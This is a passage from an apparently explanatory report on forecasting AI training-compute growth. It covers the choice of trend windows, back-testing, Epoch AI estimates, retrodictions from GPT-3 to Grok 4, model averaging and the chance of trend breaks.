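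This is a reasonable place to begin a new era, but it leaves few observations. The table lists nine records up to May 2026, and a fit to them reproduces the rate of 3.3-fold a year. Dropping the first two, from August and September 2024, lowers the rate to 2.8-fold, which reduces projected growth over five years from about 390-fold to 170-fold. Epoch AI also varied the sizes and opening dates at random to reflect its uncertainty about them. The resulting rates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, and that range doesn't include the effect of changing the start date.

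The end date will soon matter as well. Colossus 2 now holds the record, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, and the June analysis projected no much larger site before the second half of 2027. If that record stands through September 2027, average growth since August 2024 will fall to about 2.5-fold a year. If Meta's Hyperion site then reaches 3.7 million on schedule in January 2028, the average will return to 3.1-fold. Someone forecasting during the pause could mistake the wait between construction projects for a lasting slowdown.

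Electrical power capacity has grown more slowly than computing power over much the same period. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Compared with the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power, this implies that computing power per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year. A grid planner and someone forecasting training runs could therefore use the same start date but need quite different growth rates.

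## Testing the choice on later data and averaging over eras

A back-test can help a forecaster decide whether to start a trend in 2010, 2018 or 2020, and how quickly old data should lose weight. The forecaster fits the trend to the data up to a past date, then checks the result against what happened next. This gives more direct evidence than how well the trend fits past data, which doesn't settle either choice.

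### Running a back-test

1. Choose a cut-off date, such as the end of 2016, and remove every model released after it.
2. Fit the trend with each candidate window, half-life or power.
3. Extend each fit one to five years ahead.
4. Calculate each error in orders of magnitude: log₁₀(forecast) − log₁₀(outcome).
5. Move the cut-off forward by a year and repeat.
6. For each candidate and each forecast length, calculate the average error, which shows bias, and the root mean square error, which shows the typical size of a miss.

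An error of 0.3 means the forecast was twice the outcome, and an error of −1 means it was a tenth of it. The outcome should be an average, such as the mean log compute of the five largest models released in the target year, because a single frontier model typically lies 0.7 OOM from the trend.

The forecaster must also avoid hindsight. A power prior with a break in 2010 is a fair candidate only from the date when someone could have known about that break. The data should also be as they stood at the cut-off. A back-test from January 2018 that used today's much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero would hide much of the error that forecasters made at the time. Today's list of notable models also includes some that qualified through citations received years after release.

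Even a careful back-test has little data to work with. If each fit uses six values, yearly figures from 2010 to 2025 allow 55 forecasts of one year or more. Only six of those are for five years ahead, and only two of the six cover periods that don't overlap. A forecaster who compares a dozen windows, half-lives and powers on two separate periods will probably pick the winner by luck. It is safer to compare three or four candidates and keep the default unless another does clearly better at several forecast lengths.

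One-year forecasts are more numerous than longer ones, but they test the fitted growth rate less well. If the rate is wrong by 0.1 OOM a year, the forecast is off by 0.1 OOM after one year, which is hard to distinguish from the scatter, and by 0.5 OOM after five.

A back-test also can't show which window is better when the trend changes after the cut-off. If frontier growth slowed from 6.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year at the start of 2018, a five-year forecast made then would have been almost eight times too high, even if the forecaster had measured past growth perfectly.

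### Evidence from other technologies

One way to deal with the shortage of data is to pool many technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, back-tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data.

They treated log cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shock permanently shifts the level from which later changes start. An ordinary trend line instead assumes that costs return to the line after each shock. In the random walk, the growth rate is the average yearly change, and the expected squared error is roughly:

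K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past changes in the fit. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated growth rate.

For a five-year forecast, the typical error is 3.2K with five past changes, 2.6K with 16, and 2.2K with an unlimited history. A longer window helps less here than with a trend line. Halving the window doubles the variance of the estimated growth rate, while under the earlier formula for a trend line the variance rises eightfold. AI compute probably lies between these two cases, because a delayed cluster may hold back all later models, but one unusually large model doesn't permanently raise the compute of the others.

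Farmer and Lafond compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, and the longest did best. They note that a shorter window or fading weights could do better if the growth rate changes over time. Some of their technologies had breaks, but these were not large or common enough to favour short windows.

This supports using a long window by default, with two reservations. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period, a choice no forecaster could have made in advance. AI compute also had a much larger break around 2010 than a typical technology does, so the result supports using all the data since 2010 more than it supports going back to 1952.

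The pooled results also suggest that forecast errors for compute could be large. Squared errors were about twice as large as a random walk with independent shocks would produce, because unusually good or bad years tended to come in runs. Faster-improving technologies were also more erratic. The standard deviation of a technology's yearly changes was about three-quarters of its average change. If the same proportion held for compute growing 5-fold a year, a five-year forecast from six yearly changes would typically miss by 1.6 OOM, even with independent shocks. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sample, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, got only 2.3 times cheaper a year.

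### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

The best-known test of this kind for AI compute is Epoch AI's 2024 retrodiction, a prediction of events that have already happened. It starts from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) and assumes that compute grows 4-fold or 5-fold a year.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Prediction at 4-fold a year | Prediction at 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
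| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |

Both estimates lie between the two predictions. But Epoch AI got the 4-fold and 5-fold rates from data up to May 2024, which include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The test therefore shows that the trend is consistent with those models, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast them.

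Epoch AI therefore also asked what a forecaster could have predicted before GPT-3. The growth rates in training compute from data up to June 2020 (3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models) give a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra. Each range contains the later estimate of that model's compute, but the range for Gemini Ultra spans a factor of about 15.

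### Extending the test to 2025 and 2026

The rates differ more clearly over a longer period. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 1,700 times as much as GPT-3 used 62 months earlier, which implies growth of 4.2-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.8 months.

A larger training run has since appeared. *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (Info Data, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost 10²⁷ operations to train, a figure from a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026).

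The table extends GPT-3's compute at seven rates. A positive error means that the forecast was too high.

| Doubling time | Origin of the rate | Forecast for Grok 4 (FLOP) | Error for GPT-4 (OOM) | Error for Gemini Ultra (OOM) | Error for Grok 4 (OOM) | Error for GPT-6 Astra (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 9 × 10²⁸ | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.3 | +3.2 |
| 4.3 months | Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6 × 10²⁷ | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
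| 5.2 months | Frontier language models since 2020 | 1 × 10²⁷ | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 6 months | All models, 2010–2022 (rounded) | 4 × 10²⁶ | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 7.2 months | Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 1 × 10²⁶ | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 10 months | Large-scale models to 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| 2 years | Moore's law | 2 × 10²⁴ | −1.4 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −2.6 |

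The six-month doubling time does best overall, and the 3.4-month one overshoots Grok 4 by a factor of nearly 200. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, because the doubling times of 5.2, 6 and 10 months all use data from after GPT-3.

Of the four rates available to a forecaster in mid-2020, the notable-model rate came closest. Averaging it with the frontier rate on a log scale gives 4.7-fold a year. That average is off by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 4, a smaller error than either rate gives alone. For GPT-6 Astra, the notable-model rate is more accurate than the average.

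### What one pair of models can prove

Comparing two models can rule out very fast or very slow growth, but can't distinguish between moderate rates. Suppose each model typically lies 0.7 OOM from the trend. The difference between two such models then has a standard deviation of 1.0 OOM. Over the 62 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, this gives a 95 per cent range for the doubling time of 3.6 to 15 months, which excludes the 3.4-month and two-year rates but not the ten-month rate.

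Errors in the compute estimates also affect the measured growth rate. Growth since GPT-3 was 5.2-fold a year if Grok 4 used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and 3.4-fold a year if it used a third as much.

Changing either model can change the conclusion. Compute grew more than 50 million-fold in the eight years from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, or about ninefold a year, but it grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-3 was the largest model of its time, so starting from it makes later growth look slow, much as starting from AlphaGo Zero did.

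Choosing a developer other than OpenAI or xAI could make growth look slower still. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) reports how well successive Anthropic models predict text. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the same release puts most of the year's frontier Claude models at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, though a reply to that post points out that the largest may have used more. From GPT-3 to a 10²⁶ FLOP model in September 2026, compute grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. A forecaster who tested the trend on such a model would prefer the ten-month rate to the six-month one.

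A correct forecast of compute also doesn't predict ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model to date, yet assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

### The current rate

A fit to many models is better evidence of the present trend than a comparison of any two. Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 4 to 6), based on models that were among the five largest at release. The compute of these models has grown about 10,000-fold.

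At 5-fold a year, 10,000-fold growth takes 5.7 years, so the 10,000-fold figure seems to describe growth up to late 2025. If the fit also stops there, it leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which used only about twice as much compute as Grok 4 had 14 months earlier. Growth of 5-fold a year would have given a factor of 6.5. The shortfall of half an order of magnitude is within the usual scatter and doesn't establish a slowdown, but it is a good reason to refit the trend when more 2026 models have compute estimates.

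### Weighting models by BIC

When back-tests don't settle the choice, the forecaster can average over the candidates. One set of weights comes from the BIC scores used earlier to compare trends. If ΔBIC is a candidate's score minus the best score, its weight is:

w = exp(−ΔBIC/2) ÷ the sum of exp(−ΔBIC/2) over all candidates

The weights approximate each candidate's probability, assuming that all were equally likely beforehand and that one of them is right. A gap of 2 points gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 10 gives about 150 to 1.

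Applying the formula to Epoch AI's 2024 scores gives the weights below, with each candidate's latest yearly growth in brackets.

| Data | One exponential | Change of slope | Jump | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 76% (4.1-fold) | 3% (5.6-fold) | 1% (4.6-fold) | 20% |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo outliers | 0.002% (5.3-fold) | 70% (4.2-fold) | 30% (4.8-fold) | Near 0 |
| Frontier, with AlphaGo outliers | Near 0 (5.3-fold) | 4% (3.3-fold) | 96% (4.4-fold) | Near 0 |
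| Ten largest language models | 0.02% (10.0-fold) | 43% (5.0-fold) | 57% (6.7-fold) | Near 0 |

For frontier models without the outliers, the weighted average gives about 1,600-fold growth over five years. The fit with a change of slope gives 1,300-fold, and the fit with a jump gives 2,600-fold. For notable models, the hyperbolic curve's 20 per cent weight is awkward because such growth can't continue indefinitely, and a forecaster who drops that curve should say so.

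BIC weights often imply too much certainty. Fitting with equal scatter throughout might raise the weight on a single exponential from 0.002 per cent to about the same as the weight on a change of slope. Across Epoch AI's bootstrap samples, the 90 per cent range of BIC differences implies odds of between 80 to 1 and 250 million to 1 in favour of a change of slope.

The formula also doesn't work for comparing windows. Its scores are comparable only when every candidate is fitted to the same AI models, and a fit starting in 2018 uses different data from one starting in 2010.

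### Equal weights and mixtures

A forecaster can fit the trend from several start dates, make a forecast from each, and combine the forecasts. Equal weights are a reasonable start because, if chosen in advance, they at least don't favor the window that happened to fit best.

The result depends on what the forecaster combines. Averaging the growth rates gives one intermediate rate. A mixture instead keeps every rate, together with the probability that it is the right one. Its variance is:

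variance = Σ wᵢsᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − b̄)²

Here bᵢ is each rate in OOM a year, wᵢ is its weight, sᵢ is its standard error, and b̄ is the weighted average rate. The second sum measures how far the rates disagree, which the interval for an average of the rates doesn't include.

The two rates from mid-2020 show the difference. The ranges below reflect error in the fitted growth rates but not the scatter of individual models.

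| Five-year forecast from mid-2020 | Median growth | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Notable rate (3.2-fold a year) | 340-fold | 140 to 790 |
| Frontier rate (6.9-fold a year) | 16,000-fold | 7,100 to 33,000 |
| Average of the two rates | 2,300-fold | 1,300 to 4,100 |
| Mixture, half on each rate | 2,600-fold | 170 to 28,000 |

Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was about 1,300-fold over five years. That is outside the range for either single rate, at the edge of the range for the average, and well inside the range for the mixture, where the difference between the rates accounts for 94 per cent of the variance.

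However, the mixture gave only about a 5 per cent chance to growth between 790-fold and 7,100-fold, which is where the outcome fell. A mixture suits a forecaster who thinks one of the two rates is right but doesn't know which. If the true rate could lie between them, the forecaster should spread probability across the whole range.

Combining fits that nearly agree has little effect. The estimates for frontier growth since 2010 (5.3-fold a year), frontier growth since 2018 (4.2-fold) and growth of frontier language models since 2020 (5-fold) are based on many of the same models, so they are likely to share errors. Different methods can share errors too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that cost forecasts based on cumulative production usually miss in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by a similar amount.

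### Allowing for a new break

None of these averages allows for the growth rate to change during the forecast period. The breaks around 2010 and 2018 suggest that the chance of another break is roughly 10 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over five years, although counting from 1952 would give a much lower figure.

One reason to expect slower growth in frontier training compute is that it is growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold. If both trends lasted five years, the largest training run would need 32 times its present share of new computing power, or about six times if training runs also kept getting 1.4 times longer each year.

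Training runs probably can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, because developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that limit in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, compute growth would fall from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

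Compute growth could also speed up. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training, a later stage that teaches models to work through problems, has grown about tenfold every three to five months. Reasoning training started as a small share of total compute, so this looks like another case of catch-up growth. This growth could raise the total quickly for a while, but not for five years.

In the next table, growth has a 60 per cent chance of staying at 5-fold, a 30 per cent chance of dropping to 2.5-fold halfway through the five years, and a 10 per cent chance of rising to 10-fold at that point. These probabilities are illustrative judgments.

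| Five-year forecast from now | Median growth | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fit since 2020 only | 3,100-fold | 1,000 to 7,800 |
| Equal weights on fits from 2010, 2018 and 2020 | 3,000-fold | 780 to 6,500 |
| Fit since 2020 with a chance of a break | 2,400-fold | 410 to 18,000 |

Combining the three fits hardly changes the range, but allowing for a break in the trend raises the ratio of its upper end to its lower end from about eight to 44. Assuming constant growth is therefore probably a larger source of error than the choice of start date.

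### How forecasts from 2025 chose their growth rates

Papers that need compute growth as an input often take one published rate. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson ask how long a developer with a growing budget stays well ahead of one with a fixed budget. They use compute growth of 5-fold a year for 2010 to 2022, citing Sevilla and colleagues. Epoch AI gives the 2022 result as 4.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.8 to 5.3. Over five years, compute grows nearly twice as much at 5-fold a year as at 4.4-fold.

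The choice of era hardly matters in this case. Putting 4.4-fold growth into the paper's formula moves the peak of the larger developer's advantage from 3.3 to 3.4 years after the start, and even OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time moves it to 2.9 years. Gundlach and colleagues varied future investment growth and also found little effect, but they did not try a different historical period.

The past rate has more influence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. The paper's forecast uses this relationship:

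future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Whitfill and colleagues estimated past growth from OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They based future growth on OpenAI's own projections to 2030. The projected slowdown moves the forecast date for one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033.

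The period used to estimate past compute growth affects the size of the delay, because that growth is in the denominator. If future compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the paper's seven-month doubling time for horizons would lengthen to 12.3 months with past growth of 5-fold a year, but only to 10.6 months with 4-fold. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether extra compute might bring smaller gains in future, but they didn't refit past growth from another start date. They provide a web tool for trying other future compute paths.

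*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses growth of 4.5-fold a year since 2010. It multiplies this by threefold gains from better training algorithms and another threefold from improvements after training, to get effective growth of more than 30-fold a year. A footnote gives the much wider interval for 2022 to 2024, 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Multiplying that interval by the same gains gives effective growth of 14-fold to 106-fold a year, so the paper should discuss the choice between the long and short periods in its main text.

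### What a forecaster should report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the forecast and to see which choices affect it:

- the group of models, the date of the data, and any exclusions
- the period or weights, and the reason for choosing them
- the growth rate with its interval, and the rates from at least two other reasonable periods
- back-test errors in OOM for each forecast length, with the number of separate test periods
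- the final range with and without a new break, and the probability given to one

For example, a forecaster could write that compute for the five largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4- to 6-fold. If that continues, compute will grow about 3,100-fold in five years. Using the frontier growth rates since 2010 and 2018 instead gives 4,200-fold and 1,300-fold, respectively. With a 40 per cent chance of a break in the trend, the 90 per cent range for five-year growth is 410-fold to 18,000-fold.

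The forecast should also include a figure that can be checked against later data. For example, Epoch AI extrapolated current trends to about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first number can be checked within weeks, but a fair count must use the same notability rules as the forecast and treat models without compute estimates the same way.
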